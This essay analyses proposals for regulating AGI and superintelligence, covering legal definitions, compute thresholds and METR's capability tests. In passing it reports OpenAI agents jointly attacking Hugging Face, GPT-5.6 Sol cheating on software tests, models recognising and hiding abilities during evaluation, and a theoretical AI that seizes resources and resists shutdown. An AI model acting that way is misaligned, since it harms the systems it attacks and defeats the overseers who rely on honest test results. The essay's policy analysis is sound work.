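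This argument is strong when applied to misuse but much weaker when applied to loss of control. OpenAI was running its own test when its agents attacked Hugging Face, so restricting OpenAI would not have punished a toolmaker for somebody else's crime. The comparison with security tools also assumes that defenders can get the same tools as attackers, but outsiders cannot prepare their defences with a model that its developer keeps in-house.

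In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the AI Futures Project, a research group that expects very fast progress, makes the related objection that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious users, when the boldest ones determine the speed of change. Hospitals were slow to buy official prediction software, but 76% of doctors in one study the group cites had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. More importantly, the group argues, the laboratories are the first to adopt their own models. They can use AI for AI research without new customers or permission, so slow adoption elsewhere would not delay recursive self-improvement.

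After Anthropic published a chart on which Claude led 26% of the company's AI research work, Narayanan argued in a Substack note in late September 2026 that handing tasks to AI is different from automating a whole process, and that neither guarantees faster progress. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need engineers and release products only moderately faster. He expects people to keep doing the work that nobody can specify precisely enough to delegate.

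The speedup METR found at Anthropic is partial evidence against his view, but METR measured it on well-specified tasks, the kind he expects AI to take over.

Narayanan also thinks it is good that people remain a bottleneck, because that is how they stay in control. He worries about a closed loop in which AI improves AI without them, and calls it "a much more important and tractable target for regulation than compute thresholds". He is the best-known advocate of treating AI as a normal technology, but he would consider regulating the process that most worries his opponents.

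### Long and short forecasts

A separate objection is that AGI is too distant or too vague to legislate for. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the present to the start of the Industrial Revolution, when people could usefully have prepared for factories but not for computers. According to an account of their essay on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review each other's work, a law written now for superintelligence might aim at the wrong thing. They also claim, in *At a glance*, a list of their essays, that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. If so, a law meant to take effect when AGI arrived would have no obvious start date.

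The Forecasting Research Institute published the best-known long forecast, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, in June 2026. It surveyed experts and superforecasters, who are people with strong records of prediction. The median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it arrives before 2100. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree by 2100 that AGI existed. The survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

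The experts' figures imply very roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%). That is far from certain, but it is a large chance to ignore. The Institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

The AI Futures Project wrote in 2025 that AI would probably begin recursive self-improvement within two to ten years, between 2027 and 2035. It watches AI research because it wants to know when AI might advance beyond human control. The Institute asks about occupations because it needs a question that its panel can settle. An AI that did all of a laboratory's research but was a mediocre family therapist would therefore fail the Institute's test, even though it could begin the self-improvement that the AI Futures Project describes.

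Both forecasts could therefore be right for a while. But the AI Futures Project thinks the loop would quickly produce systems far better than people at almost everything, including therapy. If so, the Institute's AGI would soon follow, and a forecast of 2050 would be much too late. The two groups therefore disagree about how quickly the loop would lead to the Institute's AGI, as well as about what "AGI" means.

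Some people in the AI industry think superintelligence is close. In November Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. He was apparently reacting to an Anthropic mathematician's unverified claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help. Executives benefit when their technology sounds powerful, so Wang's timing deserves some scepticism, though he was also asking his own industry to change course.

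Uncertainty about when AGI will arrive can be a reason to prepare. *Radical Optionality*, a proposal from the Institute for Law & AI, assumes only that transformative AI is a real possibility within ten years and that its form is very uncertain. It argues that governments should build the capacity to respond to many different outcomes. The AI Futures Project adds that in early March 2020 some people dismissed a global COVID-19 pandemic as too speculative to worry about, because several of the steps leading to it had not yet happened.

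The long forecasts are a good argument against halting frontier training now, but not against hiring model testers or requiring incident reports, which a government could use long before 2050. The lack of a sudden threshold is a bigger problem for a law with a single trigger than for duties that increase gradually.

### Concentrated power and smaller firms

Narayanan and Kapoor fear that a licensing regime would give governments lasting control over which models people can publish and study. AI won't be the last technology with dangerous uses, so they expect powers created for AI to spread. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have criminalized distributing any bomb-making information online. Congress eventually passed a version limited to people who knowingly helped a crime. The government also restricted exports of encryption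 software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. Courts and later administrations undid most of the export restrictions, and online banking now depends on encryption.

These cases show that officials can overestimate a technology's dangers and underestimate its benefits. They are less helpful for AGI, because encryption software could not act by itself and the government had plenty of time to correct its mistake.

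A special regime could also concentrate power in companies, by imposing costs that only the largest can afford. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, told a panel in December that inconsistent state rules burden small businesses most and may drive some services out of a state (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Most proposals for frontier models exempt small developers by revenue or research spending, so this objection is stronger against inconsistent rules for ordinary AI products than against rules for frontier models.

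Leaving AGI without a special regime would not keep power dispersed either. Scher and colleagues worry that a handful of people could control a superintelligence, and ordinary law has few ways to stop them before they use it. The American government has already acted against Anthropic without a licensing law, using export controls and designating the company a supply chain risk.

The worry about national competition depends on how long a lead would last. The Mint columnist thinks the first laboratory with a fully self-improving model might be ahead for only a month or two. If he is wrong and the lead is permanent, the winner will have the kind of concentrated power that critics of regulation fear.

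### The Trump administration's position in December 2026

The Trump administration wants a light national standard to replace state AI laws, and is relying on voluntary promises until Congress passes one. In December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws and withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules override conflicting state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

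None of these is a statute. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission can cancel state laws. But pressure can change state law without a court victory. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law in May while lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department were still pending.

In September, while Amodei was calling for a slower pace, Trump said he was a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI and called efforts to limit the technology part of a "SICK conspiracy", according to Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). After signing the White House Accord, he created a "Super Intelligence Force", which CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reported on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence,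 leads it. It is meant to coordinate federal work so that America stays ahead, and Trump still says that nobody can slow AI down, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

The force met the Accord's signatories on 3 December and set deadlines. The companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim to" have independent board committees meet by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These deadlines make the Accord more concrete, but the White House announced no penalty for missing them.

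The administration's chip policy is in tension with its aim of staying ahead of China. Lau and colleagues report that by May the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, although none had shipped. Supporters say such sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American hardware. But allowing them makes it harder to argue that competition with China rules out a 60-day wait for American laboratories.

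The policy may change. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that the new force has to reconcile "fiercely divided" factions in the Cabinet. From January, it will also face a Democratic Congress.

### Gans's self-regulating AGI

The economist Joshua Gans (2018) asks in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* whether a self-interested superintelligence would create something more powerful than itself. He concludes that under certain assumptions it would refuse, for the same reason that people should hesitate to create a superintelligence.

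Gans starts from Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, so it turns everything on Earth into paperclips. He puts this AI in a "jungle" economy, where the strong take from the weak instead of trading. Each person has a strength s between 0 and 1 and owns resources f(s). Taking from a weaker person costs nothing, and nobody can form a coalition. The AI begins with no strength but can buy strength y at a cost c(y), and then takes everything owned by anyone weaker.

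The AI keeps buying strength as long as the next person's resources are worth more than the extra cost of overpowering that person (f(s) > c′(s)). If this holds up to s = 1, the AI takes everything. Suppose everyone owns the same amount, the total is 1, and strength s costs s²/4. After costs, the AI would have about 0.44 if it stopped halfway and 0.75 if it took everything, so it takes everything.

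Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires an AI that specialises in gaining power. The paperclip AI now faces the same problem as the people who built it. If it switched on such an AI, the new AI would be stronger and would pursue power instead of paperclips, so it would seize the paperclip AI's resources too, and nobody would make any paperclips. Making some paperclips is better than making none, so the paperclip AI leaves the new AI switched off.

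The paperclip AI would still switch on an AI that specialises in research, because the research AI could not seize anything and would also refuse to create a stronger AI. The paperclip AI would have to get its resources by trading with people, who could refuse any bargain that made them worse off.

Gans considers whether the paperclip AI could avoid the problem by giving its successor the goal of fetching resources for it. He doubts it, because the successor could never be sure it had fetched enough. It would keep gathering power as a precaution and would resist being switched off.

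But the paperclip AI refuses only because betrayal is certain in the model. Suppose trade would bring it 1% of the world's resources and a loyal successor would bring it the 75% from the example above. An AI that cared only about the expected number of paperclips would take the gamble if the chance of loyalty were more than about 1.3%. It would have even less reason to refuse if it expected its developer to replace it next year anyway.

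Gans identifies the most important assumption in his model, which is that an AI cannot make itself more powerful while keeping its original goals. If it can, it needs no separate successor, and the AI in his model takes everything again. He writes that his paper cannot settle whether an AI can do this. His model also rules out coalitions, an assumption that looks doubtful after July 2026, when about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the same attack. They gained power by cooperating, without having to build a stronger agent first.

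The model is therefore a reason to study whether AI systems can preserve their goals as they change, and Gans describes it as "not so much a call for complacency". It does not cover people who misuse AI, or companies that train a successor regardless of what the current AI system would prefer. It may even support a special rule against AI systems owning property, since Gans notes that his emphasis on control of resources is consistent with proposals for such a ban.

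### Rules that the critics would accept

Narayanan and Kapoor support transparency requirements, audits and legal protection for outside safety researchers, and complain that the federal government has delivered none of them. Jotwell points out that the pair oppose aggressive safety bills, such as the one California's governor vetoed in 2024, and that their argument does not extend to laws on deepfakes or lost jobs.

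Ball, who would supervise companies instead of models, adds that a threshold based on today's most advanced models will eventually cover small firms that may be unable to comply. Schruers wants a single national standard, and the panel he spoke on agreed that AI needs more oversight. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah on the same panel, would leave catastrophic risks to the federal government but opposed a three-year block on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

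Some critics accept more regulation than they seem to. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* dismisses the fear of an AI takeover as science fiction and rejects a treaty to ban superintelligence, partly because the same systems might design vaccines or help with climate change. Yet it also calls for independent experts to "monitor, test, and approve" at least the more powerful systems. That is an approval regime triggered by capability, which Amodei could support.

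Recursive self-improvement may be the trigger with the widest support. Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to add disclosure and audit requirements for it, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues describe. Her Republican co-author has not agreed to the changes. Such a rule would apply to a process inside a few companies, so Congress would have to decide how much human involvement is enough, but not whether any system counts as AGI. Narayanan thinks the process needs enough points at which people can intervene, but not that a person must check every task. An engineer who approves a thousand AI-designed experiments a day would technically count as one of those points, but would probably provide little supervision.

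## Whether the law can define AGI and superintelligence

A ban on superintelligence, unlike a rule on recursive self-improvement, must define the systems it covers. Before starting a project, a company needs to know whether the result would be illegal, and a court must be able to reach the same answer later from evidence.

A statute's own definition overrides ordinary usage, so the legal meaning of "AGI" or "superintelligence" depends almost entirely on the drafting. Ordinary usage won't settle what the terms mean. President Trump, for example, prefers "super intelligence" as a name for all AI because he thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence "sound fake", Common Dreams reports.

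### Capabilities, inputs and developers

A law can draw the line by what a system can do, by what went into making it, or by who made it.

A legal definition based on capabilities comes closest to what people fear, but a developer may not know what a model can do until after training it, and one who tests carelessly may never find out. Such a definition can also cover harmless systems. For example, a rule about cognitive performance might count a program as superintelligent if it beat most people at most written exams, even if it only answered questions and had no access to tools.

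The usual input is training compute, which a company can calculate before a run begins and an inspector can check from the number of chips and the hours they ran. But a very large weather model could exceed a compute threshold without endangering anyone, while a small model that designs viruses could stay well below it.

Whether a developer-based rule covers a company usually depends on the company's revenue or research spending. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for this approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), partly because a company's risky activities extend beyond any single model. Such a law does not need a precise definition of AI. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026) defines AI to include any artificial system that solves tasks requiring human-like planning, which would include a chess program. This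 broad definition does little harm because the draft reserves its main duties for the largest frontier developers.

The approach can burden a rich company's harmless projects and miss a dangerous newcomer. Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 to build superintelligence before selling any other product. It raised billions of dollars with no revenue, so a test based on revenue alone would not have covered it. A test based on research spending would do better, but it could still miss a government laboratory or a small team with a new algorithm.

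Legislators often combine these tests. California's main duties apply only if a developer exceeds both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold. Requiring both exempts more of the harmless projects, but also more of the dangerous ones.

### The wording of the two American bills

U.S. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal defined artificial superintelligence in S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Sanders and Casar defined it differently in their release of 23 September 2026, which the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprints.

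| Element | S. 2938 | Sanders and Casar's release |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Must "match or exceed" humans | Must exceed humans |
| Breadth | Most domains or tasks | Most domains |
| Autonomy | Must work effectively for long stretches, in open-ended environments, towards broad objectives | Not mentioned |
| Self-modification | Must potentially be able to change itself in ways that could plausibly circumvent human control | Not mentioned in the definition |
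| Danger | The self-modification poses "substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity" | Being able to destroy or disempower humanity is enough by itself |
| How the elements combine | All are necessary | Either superior performance or the dangerous ability is enough |
| Legal effect | Officials study such systems and propose options | Nobody may develop or deploy such a system |

How a definition combines its elements matters most. A program that could design a virus capable of killing most people, but could do nothing else, would not be superintelligence under S. 2938 because it lacks the required breadth. Sanders and Casar's definition would probably cover it because the program could help destroy humanity, although a court would have to decide whether a system has that capability if it needs people to make and release the virus.

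A system that surpassed every scientist in every field, but only answered questions and could not change itself, would meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and Sanders and Casar's, but not the one in S. 2938. The S. 2938 definition could, however, cover a system that only equals people, if it were also autonomous and able to modify itself, though most writers would call that system AGI.

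Sanders and Casar removed "match or exceed" and narrowed their earlier wording in two other ways. Their 3 September summary referred to a "broad range" of domains, which could be far fewer than most of them. It also covered AI capable of "undermining" the US government, which might have included a good disinformation tool. The later release instead requires the ability to overthrow the federal government or otherwise disempower or destroy humanity.

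Neither definition specifies which humans to use for comparison. Suppose a regulator tests a model on 100 kinds of desk work, and it beats the median adult at 85, the median professional at 60 and the best specialist at 20. The model exceeds human performance across most tasks by the first two standards but not by the third. The result also depends on how the regulator divides work into tasks. If programming counts as 30 tasks and nursing as one, a model that writes good software has a large advantage.

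This vagueness does less harm in S. 2938 because developers' duties would depend on compute, not on whether their systems are superintelligent. The Department of Energy would use the term to decide what to study. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, however, whether someone goes to prison could depend on the definition.

S. 2938 defines AI as technology that works towards "a given set of human-defined objectives", and superintelligence as a kind of AI. A developer could therefore argue that a system that had started choosing its own goals was no longer AI under the bill. Such systems are among those the bill's sponsors most want to study. A judge would probably reject the argument, since people gave the system its original objectives, but a drafter could easily remove the doubt.

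### A chess program and GPT-6 Astra

A modern chess program plays better than any human but is not superintelligent under either definition, because chess is only one domain and winning at it does not give the program the means to disempower anyone. This exclusion depends largely on the words "most domains". The Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times shortens the Sanders-Casar test to a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability". Read literally, that phrase might well include the chess program.

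S. 2938's definition of a loss-of-control scenario is less sensible. It includes any AI system that behaves contrary to its instructions or programming, so it would cover the same chess program if a bug caused an illegal move. But the department would test only systems trained with more than 10^26 operations.

GPT-6 Astra is much harder to classify, and its results on ARC-AGI-3 show why. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that measures progress towards AGI. An AI system has to work out each puzzle's rules and goals by trial and error. People can solve all the puzzles, but the best frontier model scored about 0.5% when the foundation released the test in March 2026.

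On 3 September, ARC Prize published two scores for Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions. It scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory. ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the fair figure for comparing models from different companies.

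OpenAI claimed that Astra "saturates" the test. That month, the Spanish newspaper Expansión ran an article headlined *AGI has arrived*, in which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed that Astra was AGI. ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. A very high score on its puzzles would not show that Astra could manage a construction project or comfort a patient.

Suppose, though, that a court accepted ARC-AGI-3 as evidence for one domain and treated 100% as human performance. At 62.7%, Astra would fall short. At 99.9%, it would arguably match people, which is enough under S. 2938, but Sanders and Casar's definition requires a system to exceed them. No score can be higher than 100%, so a test that people can pass completely cannot prove that a system is better than they are, except perhaps by measuring speed or efficiency.

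Which of the two scores to use depends on what the law regulates. Under a rule about models, 62.7% would be more relevant, because much of the improvement comes from software around the model. Under a rule about systems, 99.9% would be more relevant if OpenAI sold the model and that software together. S. 2938 also covers AI that someone "can easily" modify to show the listed traits. OpenAI already has the software, so the higher score would probably count even if the company sold the model without it.

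Definitions of AGI based on work would not settle whether Astra qualifies either. A puzzle score is weak evidence of whether it meets OpenAI's definition, and failing at a single occupation would disqualify it under the Forecasting Research Institute's.

A contract can avoid some of this difficulty by naming who decides whether a system is AGI. OpenAI and Microsoft agreed in October 2025 that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. A legislature could appoint a similar panel. That would settle disputes about existing systems, but a company planning its next model would still have to guess what the panel would decide.

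Astra could be subject to both bills without anyone answering the question. OpenAI has not published Astra's training compute, but if leading models now use about 10^27 operations, as Hot Air's figures imply, Astra exceeds the thresholds in both bills. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a system above the threshold during the pause that Sanders and Casar propose, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

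Astra might also be illegal for having particular dangerous abilities. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規照比核武級可囚20年* reports that the precursors banned by the Sanders-Casar bill include making unauthorised cyberattacks. OpenAI's own finding that Astra had reached its Critical level would therefore be strong evidence against Astra. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the new department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet or disable it.

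### Compute thresholds compared with GPT-4

A compute threshold avoids these arguments about what counts as human performance, but the number is hard to choose. For comparison, the research institute Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations.

OpenAI has never confirmed the figure, but two rough calculations based on leaked details support it. The model reportedly used about 280 billion parameters for each unit of text and trained on about 13 trillion units. At six operations per parameter per unit, that is 2.2 × 10^25 operations. The leaks also described about 25,000 chips running for about 95 days. If each chip performed about 10^14 useful operations per second, the total is 2.1 × 10^25. The two calculations share a source, so their agreement shows only that the leaked details are consistent with each other.

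| Rule | Training operations | Effect above the threshold | GPT-4's compute as a multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft agreement | 10^22 | Approval and monitoring | 2,000 |
| MIRI draft agreement | 10^24 | Prohibition | 20 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Presumption of systemic risk | 2 |
| Sanders-Casar bill | 10^25 | Pause in development | 2 |
| S. 2938 | 10^26 | Compulsory testing programme | 0.2 |
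| Aguirre's proposal | 10^27 | Prohibition | 0.02 |

GPT-4 already exceeds 10^25, the lowest threshold for either the EU's systemic-risk duties or the American bills. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025 because newer models had overtaken it. Under the Sanders-Casar pause, fine-tuning GPT-4 would still be illegal.

Epoch AI's *Over 30 AI models have been trained at the scale of GPT-4* counts the models that had reached that scale by June 2025. A legislator worried only about superintelligence would find a training threshold of 10^25 FLOP far too low, while one who wanted a wide safety margin would find it too high. Scher and colleagues want such a margin, and their ban begins at a tenth of that figure.

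Even a numerical threshold needs careful drafting. The U.S. Senate bill defines an advanced system as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, yet its definition of a developer includes someone "taking steps to initiate a training run". It is unclear whether a company's duties start when it plans the run or only when the run passes the threshold. The later start could be several months too late for a system that might become dangerous during training.

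### Why the link between compute and capability is weakening

Training compute was a good proxy for capability while developers improved models mainly by making them bigger and training them on more data. A reasoning model can also perform better by using more compute to answer a question. It can write out thousands of steps before answering, or try a problem many times and choose the best attempt. In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a version of OpenAI's o3 on an earlier set of puzzles. It scored 75.7% at a lower compute setting and 87.5% with about 172 times as much compute. The model's training was the same both times, so a threshold based on training compute would treat the two setups identically.

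Better algorithms weaken the link too. Scher and colleagues report that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a developer could have matched GPT-4 with less than 10^25 operations about eight months after its release, and with less than 10^24 in under three years. By the end of 2026 it would take about 3 × 10^23. Increasingly capable models can therefore stay below a fixed threshold, while larger training runs push many ordinary products above it.

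Small training runs can also add important abilities to an existing model. In January 2025, four months after OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, released Sky-T1. They used eight chips for 19 hours to teach a freely available model to reason, for less than $450. Sky-T1 matched OpenAI's model on several mathematics and coding tests. If each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, the run took about 2 × 10^20 operations, or a fifty-thousandth of the EU threshold.

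The European Commission's guidelines generally treat someone who modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The Berkeley run used far less. Distillation causes a similar problem, and S. 2938 does not specify whether the compute spent on the original model counts towards the distilled model's total.

Compute is still useful to regulators. The best models take enormous amounts of it, and a company knows when it is about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run. A compute threshold works best as a trigger for examining a model, but it can't guarantee that every model below it is safe.

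### Proposed replacements

One remedy is to update the threshold. The Standard reports that the Sanders-Casar bill would have the secretary of the new department adjust it every year, and the European Commission can also change the EU's. S. 2938 would let the energy secretary propose a completely new definition, but both houses of Congress would have to pass a resolution approving it, and the resolution would have to become law. That prevents an official from quietly weakening or expanding the programme, but approval could take longer than developing a new model.

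Aguirre's limit on running speed directly addresses reasoning models, but at 10^20 operations per second it is very high. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, a system would need 250,000 chips to reach the limit, so ordinary reasoning models would fall well below it. A lower limit might work better, but it could also restrict a harmless chatbot with millions of users unless the law counted each copy separately.

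Others would use compute only as a first filter and let regulators rely on tests of particular abilities. The EU AI Act already allows some of this, because its compute threshold creates only a presumption. Amodei's capability thresholds would rely on tests even more. These thresholds could still track real dangers as training methods change, but companies would be less certain in advance what the law required.

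Ball and Ramakrishnan's focus on the developer avoids much of this uncertainty, because a company can check its research budget more easily than its model's abilities. It works well for duties such as reporting incidents and admitting inspectors, but a ban would still need a definition of what is prohibited, because banning everything a large company makes would go too far.

### Outcomes and precursors

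Some campaigners have proposed banning any AI that could lead to human extinction. *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*, an essay by a lawyer, objects that a rule defined only by the outcome cannot apply until the damage is done. A developer might sincerely believe that its system was safe, and if it was wrong, nobody would be left to enforce the law.

The essay proposes banning precursors. Governments already do this in health and safety law and export controls, where a company can break a rule without hurting anyone. For example, a factory breaks the law by storing explosives next to a furnace, even if no fire starts. The lawyer would impose strict liability for comparable conditions in AI, so prosecutors would not have to prove what a developer intended.

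The lawyer also wants precise thresholds, like those in nuclear agreements. The 2015 agreement with Iran limited uranium enrichment to 3.67% and the stockpile to 300 kilograms, and inspectors could measure both without deciding whether Iran meant to build a bomb.

This objection is much weaker against the main proposals for a ban, because a campaign slogan can be vague as long as the statute is precise. Aguirre and the MIRI researchers rely on limits to compute. Sanders and Casar would ban AI that is able to disempower humanity, even if no one has used that ability, and they go further by also banning a list of precursors.

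But "sufficient capabilities" to destroy humanity is still a hard phrase for a criminal court to apply. American judges can strike down a criminal law that doesn't give people fair notice of what it forbids. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court invalidated part of a sentencing law that covered crimes presenting "a serious potential risk of physical injury", because judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and then guess how much risk was enough. But the Court accepted that juries can judge the risk of what someone actually did. A prosecutor with test results from an actual model would therefore be in a stronger position than one who relied on predictions about what such models usually do.

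The bill's recklessness standard also helps. According to Tom's Guide, the bill's prison terms are for people who recklessly break certain provisions, and recklessness usually means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it. An executive who had told investors to expect superintelligence within a year would struggle to claim that its arrival was a surprise, while an engineer who had honestly expected an ordinary model would have a better defence. That is fair to the engineer, but it leaves the most dangerous accidents, the ones nobody expected, to the other rules.

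Companies can, however, design around precise precursors. In 1994 Congress banned semi-automatic rifles that accepted detachable magazines and had at least two listed features, such as a bayonet mount or a flash suppressor. Manufacturers removed the features and sold very similar rifles. An AI company told to stay below 10^25 operations could likewise train several smaller models and combine them. The lawyer recognises that companies subject to civil fines learn to satisfy the letter of a rule, but a precise number makes this easier.

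Nuclear negotiators also had the advantage that physicists knew which materials a bomb required. Nobody knows how to build superintelligence, so any list of its precursors is partly a guess. The sensible course is to combine measurable limits with a short list of dangerous abilities and let a regulator add to both. Chip counts are easier to check than abilities, because a model that can evade shutdown may also be able to hide that ability during a test.

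## Whether regulators can test such systems in time

If a model can hide an ability during a test, it undermines almost every kind of regulation discussed so far. Under the EU AI Act, a provider evaluates its model to decide whether the systemic risks are acceptable. Under a frontier safety framework, a developer adds safeguards when a test reveals a dangerous capability, and under Amodei's plan, an agency would use test results to approve or block a model. A judge in a human rights case would also want evidence of danger. A ban enforced by counting chips and operations does not need tests, but its supporters would still need some way to decide when to lift it.

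The test has to measure the capability correctly, and someone with the power to act has to see the result before a newer model makes it irrelevant. Meeting one requirement doesn't ensure the other, because an accurate result could still arrive too late and a result reported within a week could be wrong by a factor of twenty.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of what AI agents can do. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the model would complete on half its attempts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. The tasks are mainly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the AI agent on each task six times. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks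 that take people about two hours, and the agent usually finishes them several times faster.

METR fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, a model with horizon h completes a task that takes people time t with probability 1/(1 + (t/h)^k), where k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If k is 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon completes 80% of three-hour tasks, half of 12-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks.

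The same formula shows why the strongest models are hard to measure. A model with a 48-hour horizon would complete about 98% of one-hour tasks, and the 12-hour model about 92%, so short tasks barely separate them. On 48-hour tasks, the first would complete 50% and the second 20%. Evaluators therefore need many very long tasks, but The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks took 16 hours or more. In May 2026, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

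The problem had already appeared with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated the model's time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein said, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Adding longer tasks helps, but each one requires paying several experts for a week or more of work.

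### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June, METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. The model's result depended heavily on how METR scored those attempts.

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
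|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | none given |

All three figures come from the same data. The top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. If a law required a licence for any model with a horizon above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would need one under two of the three methods, but not under METR's usual one.

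It isn't obvious which method a regulator should choose. Counting cheating as failure can understate a model's ability, since the model might have been able to solve the task honestly, but counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. For someone worried about loss of control, the cheating may be more informative than any of the three numbers.

METR considered none of them robust. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. It based this partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and partly on the long-term trend in AI progress. The inference was sensible, but a regulator most needs a test to catch a sudden jump in capability, and the long-term trend is little help in detecting one.

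### Checkable tasks and real research

METR published new results on 20 November, using longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information as reporting that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish is doubling every 3.6 months.

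The models did much worse on tasks that required judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Critics had long complained that METR's tasks were unrealistic. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that software scores the tasks, that the agent never has to deal with anyone else, and that very few tasks punish mistakes. He also thinks the group of people METR timed was too small and unrepresentative. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

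Data from inside the laboratories support the critics. In November OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of its research tasks lasting two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March (TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). This implies that the agents' 50% horizon, the task length at which they succeed half the time, would be a few hours at most on OpenAI's real research, far below a working week. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that the horizon at 80% reliability is about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after some adjustments, and nine minutes for Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. But OpenAI's success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, so Naam's figures are better evidence of how capable the agents are than of whether they are improving quickly.

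The best measure for a regulator to use depends on the danger. A break-in clearly succeeds or fails, so METR's original tasks are a fairly good guide to models' hacking ability. Recursive self-improvement also requires judging which experiments are worth running, so the time horizon measured on those tasks probably overstates how capable models are at it.

### Models that recognise a test

Every test of an AI model relies on the model behaving much the same when nobody is testing it. Volkswagen's diesel cars behaved differently, because their software recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Regulators found out after researchers measured the cars' emissions on the road. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software for this purpose, but an AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

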